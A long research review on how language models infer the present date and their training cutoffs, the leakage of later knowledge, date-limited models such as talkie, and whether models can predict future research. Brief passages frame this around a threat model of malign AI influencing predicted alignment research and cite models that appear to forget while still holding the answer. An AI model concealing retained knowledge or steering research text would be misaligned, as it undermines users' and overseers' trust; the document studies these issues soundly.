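How far ahead a model has to predict depends partly on the date it takes as the present. Suppose that in October 2026 someone asks for a post dated October 2028, two years away. A model that takes the present to be 2023 has to predict five years, including three that have already passed. If malign AI has a 10% chance each year of taking over research text, the risk is 19% over two years but 41% over five. The model would also be predicting research from years whose real research she can already read. The mistake is worse if she asks for research from two years ahead without giving a date, because the model might then write something for 2025.

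### Two ways to find the year

A writer's choice of verb tense shows what they take to be the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by Suze van Adrichem and four colleagues at Stanford University, uses this to find which year a model treats as the present. The researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and measured the probability of each possible next word. "Was" and "were" place the year in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" place it in the present or future. The tense-based year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

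Across 13 base models, the tense-based year was on average 0.85 years away from the training cutoff. It was too early for eight models, correct for four and too late for one, and on average it was about eight months early. Adding a month to the opening reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, which the monthly version placed in January 2029, five years after its training data ended.

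The year a model treats as the present seems to come from the text it was trained on last. Developers trained the OLMo2 models first on a large public web collection and then on a smaller, better one, also public. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with past or present verbs in these collections. Their two counting methods gave 2017 and 2020 as the present year for the first collection, and 2023 and 2024 for the second. The present year for the two models they studied moved from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage of training to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

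The models' factual answers were a much poorer guide to their cutoff dates than their grammar was. The researchers had base models complete sentences about the most recent Summer Olympics, Nobel Peace Prize and other recurring events. The models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time.

One can also ask a model what year it is. Base models answer inconsistently. Across ten differently worded prompts, the base version of OLMo2-1B gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the first step in turning a base model into an assistant, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the dialogues. When the researchers removed every example containing a year, the model settled on 2021, and when they shifted all the years by a fixed amount, its answer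 shifted with them. The year an assistant states therefore depends heavily on its tuning data, which may be newer or older than the rest of its training data.

The two years also depend on different parts of the model's internal activity. For verb tense, the researchers found a single direction in that activity, at the last token of the year, that largely determines which verb the model chooses. Copying the value along that direction from one year's prompt into another's usually changed the tense to match the first year. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, where the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

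### Trying to change both years

Developers often put the date in a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with a system prompt giving the year as 2023, then changed the year in the prompt to each year from 1900 to 2250. The model correctly stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year inferred from its use of tense matched in only 1.7%. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

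They also tried fine-tuning the model on dialogues with shifted years and editing its weights, the internal numbers set during training. The table gives the results for three target years.

| Method | Target 2005: stated / by tense | Target 2029: stated / by tense | Target 2041: stated / by tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2005 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2041 / 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2041 / 2040 |
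| Editing the stated year | 2005 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2041 / 2020 |
| Editing verb tense | 2023 / 1999 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2041 |

Each kind of edit changed the year it targeted and left the other near 2023. Fine-tuning on shifted years worked better when the shift was forward than when it was backward. Even for forward shifts, the tense results are weaker than they look, because the tense-based year marks only the first point where present and future forms become more probable than past ones. For the target year 2041, the model's choice of tense across the whole range from 1900 to 2250 fit worse than giving past and future equal probability throughout.

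The 1.7% is also a little misleading for short horizons. It represents six of 351 target years. Since the tense-based year always fell between 2019 and 2030, all six matches must be among those twelve years. Prompting therefore matched half of the nearby targets and none of the distant ones. Someone who only needs to move a model from 2023 to 2026 has a better chance than 1.7%, though this result comes from one small model.

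Larger models don't reliably do better. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, both from Alibaba, stated every target year correctly. The year implied by the 27B model's use of tense matched the target 53.3% of the time, the best result among the models tested, compared with 1.1% for the 9B model.

Asking a model for the date is a poor way to check whether a prompt has set it. A model might give the year as 2028 and then write a post in which the events of 2027 are still to come. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present. Where a provider reveals token probabilities, people could add "In 2027 there" to their prompt and check whether the next verb is more likely to be in the past or future tense. This check is still indirect, because nobody has shown that a model's forecasts start from the year its verb tenses imply.

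The subject of a prompt may also unintentionally change the date a model assumes. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a forum post, describes questions that name a month but no year. When asked about the Black population of Alabama in June, models described the era of segregation. A request about an old-fashioned subject might similarly make a model assume the current date is earlier than the user intends.

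### Why models place their cutoff too early

A model has trouble working out when its data ended because people keep writing about a year long after it is over. By 2023, there were far more pages about the events of 2020 than there had been in 2020 itself (tianpan.co, 2026).

Suppose people write 100 pages about a year's events during that year, 50 the next year, 25 the year after that, and so on. A collection that ends in December 2025 then contains 100 pages about 2025, 150 about 2024, 175 about 2023, and nearly 200 about each much earlier year. A model that predicts 200 pages for a complete year might infer that the collection stopped halfway through 2025. A better model could correct for this, since dated pages show how long people took to write about earlier years. But it would have to learn the correction from a single collection, in which the latest year has the fewest pages.

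Old text in new collections makes the problem worse. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

RedPajama, a model trained partly on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data came from versions written before 2023. Most of these were in web crawls, which pick up many old copies of articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but Cheng and colleagues found that pairs of pages differing only in their spacing had survived the filters. Removing duplicates can even make the effective cutoff earlier.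 A dataset called the Pile included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff close to that month. A model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies on the web then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

The method did better on *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when the tested models' web data ended. The old copies therefore skew the estimates mostly for pages that people keep revising. In the later Stanford comparison, the Wikipedia method's estimates of when training data end were off by 2.71 years on average and too early for all 13 models.

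A model may also know recent facts and still answer with older ones. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 20,000 questions for *Set the Clock*, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2022 answers to questions it could already sometimes answer correctly. This improved its score for 2022 by up to 62%, even though neither the training questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers raised its score for 2010 to 2.8 times the original. The model already had much of the recent knowledge but answered by default as of an earlier date. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contains less about recent years, but they didn't test that explanation.

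These models are old, but the mismatch persists. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about recent events. According to tianpan.co's *Knowledge Cutoff Is a Silent Production Bug* (2026), it found that one major model's knowledge ended ten months before its official cutoff. Models can be further off when asked for their own cutoff. Tianpan.co reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021 but knew about events up to September 2023.

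### What a well-calibrated model would guess

Even a model that knew its cutoff exactly would be wrong to take that date as the present. Nobody can use a model before its training ends, and companies then spend months testing it before release. People go on using it for months or years after that. A sensible guess is therefore

date of use = inferred cutoff + correction + release lag + time since release

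where the correction allows for the tendency to infer a cutoff that is too early.

The release lag is easy to estimate from published dates. The dates for the Claude models below come from the web page *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). The cutoff for GPT-5 comes from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a paper that compares what models know with what they claim to know.

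| Model | Training data end | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |

The two companies may mean different things by a cutoff. The same web page lists an earlier "reliable" cutoff for each Claude model, before which the model's knowledge is more dependable. The three Claude lags are seven or eight months when counted from those dates.

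Time in use varies much more. In June 2026, the web page still listed Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as current, eight or nine months after their release, but marked Opus 4.1 as deprecated after ten. Other models stay in use far longer. Tianpan.co reports that a model with an October 2023 cutoff was still the default in many companies' products in early 2026. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested GPT-4o, which has the same cutoff, as one of its four frontier models in 2026. None of these sources gives the average age of a model when someone uses it, which the formula requires.

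Suppose a model's data seem to end in March 2025, but the true date is four months later. The company releases the model three months after that, in October 2025, and people use it steadily for 18 months. The average use then comes nine months after release, so the best guess for the present is

March 2025 + 4 + 3 + 9 months = July 2026

With a lag of 11 months, as for GPT-5, the average date would be March 2027. The model should also spread its probability around the average. In the first case, a question asked on a random day has about a one in six chance of being asked in 2025, two in three in 2026, and one in six in 2027, so a model that always gave its cutoff year, 2025, would usually be wrong.

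Pretraining doesn't teach a model to guess a date after its cutoff. Every document it trains on predates the cutoff, so a model that predicted text from later months would score slightly worse. The habit has to come from later training. The shifted-year experiment suggests that developers could quite easily teach an assistant to state a later year. When the shift was six years, the tense-based year moved too.

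Developers can give an assistant the date, and many do, but the assistant still lacks information about what has happened since its cutoff. If a model's data end in July 2025 and someone asks it in October 2026 for text from October 2028, it has to fill in more than three years of events, though only two of those years are in the future for the person asking. The date still helps, because a request made then shows that people are still using the model and asking about research, which makes some of the worst possibilities for the missing months less likely. Adding recent news to the prompt would help more, as long as the model doesn't dismiss it as fake, as Gemini 3 did.

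### Telling a model to forget

Some requests need a model to predict from an earlier date, such as 2015, when malign AI was much less likely to exist, or to continue a history that split from ours in 2000. The easiest method is to tell the model that its knowledge cutoff is that date.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on three kinds of question. Some were directly about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States. Others were about what a word meant before it gained a new sense, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The third kind was about the consequences of an event the model was not supposed to know about. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know that the pandemic would delay them until 2021.

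Averaged over three models, the instruction worked 82.5% of the time on facts and 70% on word meanings, but only 19.2% on consequences. This is a serious weakness for altered histories, which consist mostly of consequences. A model told that there was no pandemic might leave out the disease but still describe everyone working from home. Models trained to reason at length did better on questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length.

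Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their cutoff in one sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its date. On a stricter scoring of the questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling the model to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later events while reasoning. (The higher starting point here partly reflects a different selection of questions, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier 19.2%.)

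They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 events from the thirteenth century onwards had ever occurred, with cutoffs between zero and nine years before each event. The plain instruction succeeded 72% of the time on average and the two-step version 89.5%. But the right answer with these cutoffs is always no, so a model that answered no every time would score 100%.

A model can give the right answer and still use what it was told to forget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers. The others resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well.

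They measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers they had seen. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned widely reported events such as elections too thoroughly to set them aside. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and listed the parliaments that had already ratified its membership as evidence.

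Two checks make it unlikely that the later questions were just harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on both groups. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model's data could have covered.

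Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than the others, 0.086 against 0.064, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. This can be consistent with their better results on questions like the Olympics one, where a model succeeds by working out which answer someone in 2018 would have given. A forecast can improve whenever knowledge of the outcome shifts the model's probability, even if the reasoning never mentions that outcome. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not enough to check that it hasn't used later knowledge.

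*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) gives some evidence of how this happens inside a model. It describes models fine-tuned to forget information on request. Their internal activity still pointed to the answer until the final layer, where they switched to saying they had forgotten it. The paper calls this pretending to forget.

Even a small failure to forget could undo much of the safety that people hope to gain by asking about the past. In the earlier example, asking about 2015 instead of today cut the chance of malign AI from 1% to 1 in 100,000, so 99% of answers came from a world without malign AI. Suppose a prompt sets the date to 2015, but the model still gives a 10% probability that the text comes from today. Its probability of malign AI then rises to about 1 in 1,000. People in that example also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the condition by themselves, so only half of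 the model's answers would come from a world without malign AI.

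## Training models to predict text from later periods

Telling a model to forget later events doesn't remove its knowledge of them, so only training can produce a model that really predicts from 2015. Predicting later text from earlier text may also need special training, because developers usually shuffle text from many years together. A model may train on news from 2022 before news from 2015, and nothing requires it to predict forward in time. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure that a model trained this way would ever forecast, but they thought it quite likely that people could train one to do so. They proposed training on text in date order or attaching a date to every document.

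### Text in order of date

In time-ordered training, a model has to predict, at every step, text newer than anything it has trained on. Jermyn had this kind of training in mind for his near-future requests. But the gaps between the older and newer text are short, and people want research from years ahead.

A 20-year collection of text, for example, contains about 7,300 one-day gaps but at most four separate five-year gaps. Developers could skip five years ahead during training, but once the model has trained on the later text, the years in between are no longer its future. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model gets either few examples or short gaps. They think a model that reliably predicts the next minute could probably be made to predict much further by repeating the step, but they are less confident that a model trained on short gaps could predict across a long one in a single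 step.

Repeating the step works only if errors don't build up. Suppose each predicted day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a mistake that later days never correct, such as a dead politician who goes on giving speeches. The chance of getting through five years without one is

0.999¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 16%

Training on text in chronological order also doesn't specifically reward forecasting. If a minister resigns, training on that day's news adjusts the model so that it would have given the resignation a higher probability. The model can get there either by becoming better at anticipating resignations or by memorising this one. Memorising is probably easier, and it doesn't help the model predict next year's news.

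### How quickly predictions get worse

Experiments from before the proposal give some idea of how hard it is to predict text across long gaps in time. For *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained models at DeepMind on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. They used two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts. The table gives the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits, so lower is better.

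| Test text | Training includes the test period | Training stops in 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

An increase of 16% is about 0.2 bits per word. The gap widened steadily over the two test years. The percentages depend partly on how much of the comparison model's training text came from the test period, which was 35% for the larger news collection but only 6% for the smaller one.

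Predictions of proper nouns and numbers got worse fastest, and predictions got worse faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The models did especially badly on 287 words that had been rare or absent before, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. Their perplexity on these words was about 110, five times the overall figure. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was only 76 if the first mention was still in the model's working memory, because the model could copy it, but over 2,700 if the first mention was no longer there. A little recent text in the prompt can therefore make later text much easier to predict, but no one can supply text from a future year such as 2031.

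Making the model 60% larger lowered its perplexity by 5.5% but didn't significantly slow its decline on later text. On text from late 2019, the smaller model trained with recent data beat the larger one trained without it. This is weak evidence about current models, which are many times larger than the largest one tested (448 million parameters).

Lazaridou and colleagues also continued training a model on new articles as they appeared, which resembles time-ordered training. On scientific abstracts, the updated model overtook the comparison model after only about a week of new data. On news, its perplexity on new words fell from 110 to 66. But the model forgot some of what it had learned about the past, and on the news collections it still got slowly worse over time. The method helps by shortening the gap between training and test, but it doesn't teach a model to predict across a longer gap.

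### Writing the year in front

Hubinger and colleagues' other method, labeling text with a date and web address, lets someone ask directly for text from a future date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues at Google had already tested a simple version in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before sentences from news articles and had the model fill in missing names and dates. They trained it on a million articles from each year from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 and 2020.

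They compared this model with one trained on the same articles without dates, and with nine models each trained on a single year. For later text, they used the 2018 model of these nine.

| Training | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 11.7 | 14.4 | 23% |
| A separate model for each year | 13.6 | 23.3 | 71% |
| Year in front of the text | 11.3 | 13.6 | 20% |

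The prefix helped a little on later text. Training only on 2018 did much worse than training on all nine years, even though 2018 was closest to the test period.

The researchers also wrote over 50,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change, such as which team an athlete plays for. On questions about 2019 and 2020, the prefix raised the score from 19.8 to 22.2 out of 100, with partial credit for answers that shared some words with the right one. But the researchers report that no model predicted any fact that changed after the training period. The dated model scored higher because it was better at carrying over facts that had stayed the same.

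One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell prediction from recall. For 2019, the dated model correctly answered that the British politician Nigel Farage belonged to the Brexit Party, while the undated model named his old party. Both models were built from T5, a Google model trained on web text collected in April 2019, when the press was already covering the new party. The dated model probably recalled the answer from that text.

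The clearer gain was in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for each year from 2019 to 2029. The dated model lost confidence faster when the fact had already changed during the previous decade.

They then wrote 86 questions about future locations. The Space Needle will almost certainly stay in Seattle, for example, but the NBA All-Star Game moves every year. A sensible model should spread its probability over more cities for the game than for the tower, and the difference should grow with time. An older T5 model without the news training was equally confident about both kinds of question, no matter how far ahead they asked. The dated model became less certain for later years about things that move often. Its certainty about things that rarely or never move stayed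 about the same until 2022, after which it also became less certain about things that never move. Dhingra and colleagues caution that they chose the questions by hand and that the measure also depends on how many answers are possible.

The model therefore learned something from the dates about how much the world would change, but not what the changes would be. That is still useful to someone who asks for a post from 2031, since sampling from a realistic range of futures is better than repeating the present. But the improvement lasted about four years, slightly less than the five-year horizon that Jermyn suggested.

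Dates don't always help this much. For the University of Vienna master's thesis *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, Dvorkina (2025) fine-tuned the OLMo language model on historical English with several kinds of date labels, which had little effect on perplexity. Combining separate models for different periods worked better. Dvorkina's combined model can draw on whichever period suits a historical text, whereas in the news results, the separate models did worst on later text because text from 2020 suits none of the periods from 2010 to 2018.

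### Predicting the date along with the words

A model can also learn to infer a date from a text. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained a model called TLM-1 to do this while also filling in missing words. They started from an existing model with 400 million parameters and used about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. They put one of 30 year labels at the start of each text and hid it 90% of the time, so that the model usually had to work out the year from the words. The training error was

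total error = 0.5 × error on the year + 1.0 × error on the words

By the end, TLM-1's first guess was right for 70% of the hidden years and 54% of the hidden words.

A simple query still went wrong. Duderstadt and Helm asked the model to complete "President ___ made a speech today" for each year. It always favoured Obama, even for the 1990s. They use Bayes' rule to separate out the causes:

P(word | sentence, year) = P(word | sentence) × P(year | sentence with word) / P(year | sentence without word)

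The first factor on the right is how likely the word is in that sentence, regardless of the year. It can be badly skewed because the original model trained mostly on recent, undated text, or the new training text mentions some presidents more than others. The last factor corrects for the wording of the question. For example, a sentence that mentions smartphones suggests a recent year, whatever word fills the gap.

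Suppose that, regardless of the year, the model gives Obama a probability of 90% and Clinton 1%. Suppose also that it considers 1995 fifty times as likely for the sentence with Clinton's name as for the one with Obama's. The odds on Clinton in 1995 are then

0.01 / 0.90 × 50 ≈ 0.56

so the model still prefers Obama. Duderstadt and Helm replace the first factor with equal probabilities for the few most plausible words. The odds on Clinton become 50 to 1, and in their test the corrected answers matched each president's term. People asking about the future could face the same problem, since the sheer number of present-day documents may outweigh what the model has learned about how text changes. But this correction can only choose among words on the list, and a future president may not be on it.

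TLM-1 has no label for 2020 or any later year. A model that takes the year as a prefix in digits can be given a later year, though the model may not respond sensibly. TLM-1's 30 year labels all started training with the same internal representation, and nothing in training specified their order. By the end, they lay along a curve in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that extending the curve past 2019 would give a label for later years, which could be used to forecast how likely future language is.

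They haven't tested this, but the test seems simple. Someone could train a model on text up to 2014, extend the curve to 2019, and compare the predictions with what people wrote. The gradual trends that TLM-1 picked up, such as Americans describing themselves as more "concerned" and less "happy" about the future, might continue for a few years. Extending the curve would be less likely to predict an event like the pandemic, which didn't follow from any trend in how people wrote.

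Using this method in a chatbot would also require some changes. TLM-1 reads a whole text at once, but most language models predict each word using only the words before it. Such a model can't use the text to infer the date if the date label comes first, and it can't use the date to predict the text if the label comes last. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting labels at random points, which would give the model some training in both tasks.

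### A model that stops in 1930

The methods so far reach at most a few years past the training data. A model trained only on old text allows tests over much longer gaps, because people already know what happened next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931.

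They measured how surprising the model found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, taken from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Since the descriptions differ in length, they divided the surprisal by the number of bytes:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Surprisal rose after talkie's 1930 cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Descriptions of 1960s events may already contain so many unfamiliar names and inventions that later ones can hardly be more surprising. The levelling-off therefore doesn't show that talkie predicts 2010 as well as 1970 in any useful sense.

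Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test and included a modern model for comparison. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913, and collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. For each of the three date-limited models they plotted, surprisal started to rise around the model's cutoff. For a modern Llama model, it stayed about flat and fell slightly for recent events, so the rise isn't just because descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict. However, the scored text included the year of each event, and a model trained only on text from before 1914 will assign high surprisal to "1985" whatever happened that year.

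Surprisal also reflects style. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite everyday questions from a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. The questions covered topics like cooking and fishing, so the change had little to do with knowledge of events. Wording probably affects surprisal at least as much as it affected these scores, because surprisal measures wording directly.

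### Low surprisal and a correct account

A model can thus assign fairly high probability to later text without being able to predict what the later world is like. To test whether it can predict events, one could compare the probabilities it assigns to a true description and a false one that uses the same words, such as "Germany invaded Poland" and "Poland invaded Germany". Suppose the model needs 147 bits to encode the true version of a longer, 100-byte description and 150 bits to encode the false one. The three-bit difference means that it assigns the true version eight times the probability. Learning the vocabulary of the 1940s might save 20 bits on each version, which would improve the model's score a good deal without changing that ratio.

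Lists of historical events contain only things that happened, so they can't provide this comparison alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a related problem with forecasting questions that researchers generate from news reports. News reports are more likely to cover events that happened than the many that unsurprisingly didn't, and some of the questions are so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand.

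The other check is to ask the model to describe the later world. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely. Its account of 2026 had a billion people living in Europe, iron railways across the continent, and steamships that took ten days between London and New York. The ten-day crossing is worse than a mistaken forecast, because the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. The model seems to have written what an author from an earlier period might have imagined about the future. The same problem occurs when a model is asked for text from 2050 and writes a present-day story, though one answer can't show how often this happens.

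The age of talkie's training text only partly explains why it writes a poor account. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation, but on modern web pages. This model did better on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models scored similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining difference comes from the mix of subjects and from errors in scanned text. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

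The twin also helps test how far a model can go beyond its data. Talkie's training text contained no computer programs, but the model could write very simple ones in Python when given a few examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, though they slowly improved with more training computation. This is generalisation to something new, but the examples supplied most of what was new.

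Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. This weakens Jermyn's worry that a cutoff before the internet would leave too little data, at least for a model at that level. The group also hoped to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026.

### Leaks from later years

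These tests assume that the model has no information from after its cutoff, which is hard to ensure. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act. A good forecaster might have guessed Roosevelt, who was governor of New York in 1930, but no forecaster could have named the Act. The model also had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

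Later text gets into the training data through wrong dates in library records and through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to recognise out-of-period phrases, but it missed some. Modern transcription software can also add facts that aren't on the page when it misreads the text. Turning the model into a chatbot adds another risk, because developers usually rely on modern examples or modern AI judges. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used a Claude model to rate talkie's answers. After that training, a smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article.

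Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM's tuning data, requiring every answer to use words from a particular source written before 1914, apart from a short list of common words. Some later knowledge still got in. They traced two cases, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that began before 1914. The library records gave the year each series started, so the filter let later volumes through.

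To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues described events to each model and asked it to identify and date them. The chatbot version of talkie gave the right year and correct further details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When the year wasn't counted, it gave correct details for about nine of the later events. TypewriterLM's low rate of correct answers about later events is weaker evidence that little leaked in, because its best score before its cutoff was only 6.2%, and a model that can't recall its training data will also fail to recall what leaked into it.

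Even for talkie, this test seems to miss a good deal of leakage, since the model clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency. A correct answer about a later event doesn't prove a leak, though, because good forecasting would also produce correct answers. The better a model's forecasts look, the more reason there is to suspect leakage, so anyone hoping to find a model that predicts the future well has to rule it out case by case.

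### Models with a cutoff for every year

Economists have a practical reason to train models with cutoff dates in recent decades. They want to test whether a model could have predicted the market from the news, but an ordinary model's training data may already reveal what the market did. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the question never appears in that data. If a model is asked to forecast from 2022 whether a country will enter a recession in 2023, any text written between 2022 and the model's cutoff can contain clues to the answer.

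Instead of training a new model, developers can filter an existing model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) presents a system that splits a forecast's rationale into separate claims, checks the date of each, and regenerates the forecast if any claim is too recent. But this check could miss later knowledge that influences a forecast without appearing in the rationale. In tests by Li and colleagues, models' forecasts benefited from later knowledge even though their reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

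For *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues instead trained a series of models, each only on text available by a given date. They used the models' readings of financial news to predict the next day's stock returns. Investments based on these predictions earned about as much for their risk as those based on leading ordinary models, so later knowledge seems to have given the ordinary models little advantage here. This is encouraging for short forecasts, but the task mostly requires understanding today's news. Lazaridou and colleagues had similarly found that a model whose training had ended a year earlier did just as well as an up-to-date one when they gave both models the article containing the answer.

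Longer forecasts need a more careful baseline. *Reading or Remembering* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models on economic growth at past dates, giving them only the date. It scored the answers by the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen period of strong growth above one of weak growth, so guessing gives 0.5. Models whose training ended before the dates still scored up to 0.64, because they had learned general associations with dates and eras. A score of 0.6 is therefore no evidence of memory or insight about a particular year. Most modern models scored higher than the date-limited ones on the same questions, which suggests that they had memorized the outcomes.

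Several groups have trained series of models with a separate cutoff for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a chatbot whose training data stops in 1999, which leaves over two decades of later text for testing. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents another yearly series, in which the instruction-tuning data also stops at each model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues mention yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 and sizes of up to 4 billion parameters. These models are small, but researchers could use them together to measure how forecasts get worse further into the future. With 25 cutoffs and test text through 2024, they could test 24 models on text from one year after the cutoff and 15 on text from ten years after.

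Such a series could also test the two training methods directly. Researchers could train one version of each model on shuffled text, one on text in date order and one on text with date labels, and then ask all of them to choose between true and false accounts of later years. The 15 ten-year tests wouldn't be independent, though, because they would cover overlapping decades. For example, the tests of the five models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 would all include the same pandemic.

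## How well models predict research not yet done

Even a model that predicted text from later years well would help alignment only if that text contained research people could use. A model might be able to guess which topics will become popular, or choose the likelier of two results when given both, without being able to write a sound result before anyone has found it. Jermyn's request that a model predict the Alignment Forum five years from now depends mostly on the last ability, but nearly all the evidence concerns the first two.

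### Writing abstracts for a later year

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, made what they believe was the first systematic attempt to generate documents from a later year. They trained models on 37,816 abstracts of natural language processing papers from 2003 to 2019 and tested them on 5,529 from 2021. All the models started from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so they can't have trained on the test abstracts.

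To the model's score for each possible next word, Li and Flanigan added a correction for how the word's use was changing:

new score(word) = ordinary score(word) + trend(word, year)

A small neural network calculates the trend from the word's history over the preceding years. The simplest version uses the word's frequency in each year. For example, "pretrain" became much more common after 2018, so the network should raise its score. Another version uses the contexts in which the word appeared. This version tended to put fashionable terms in the wrong places, and one abstract it generated introduced information extraction as its focus but then switched to summarising documents. The final version therefore adjusts the correction at each word to fit what the model has already written.

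For comparison, Li and Flanigan trained GPT-2 on the same abstracts without the correction, using either all earlier years or only the most recent ones.

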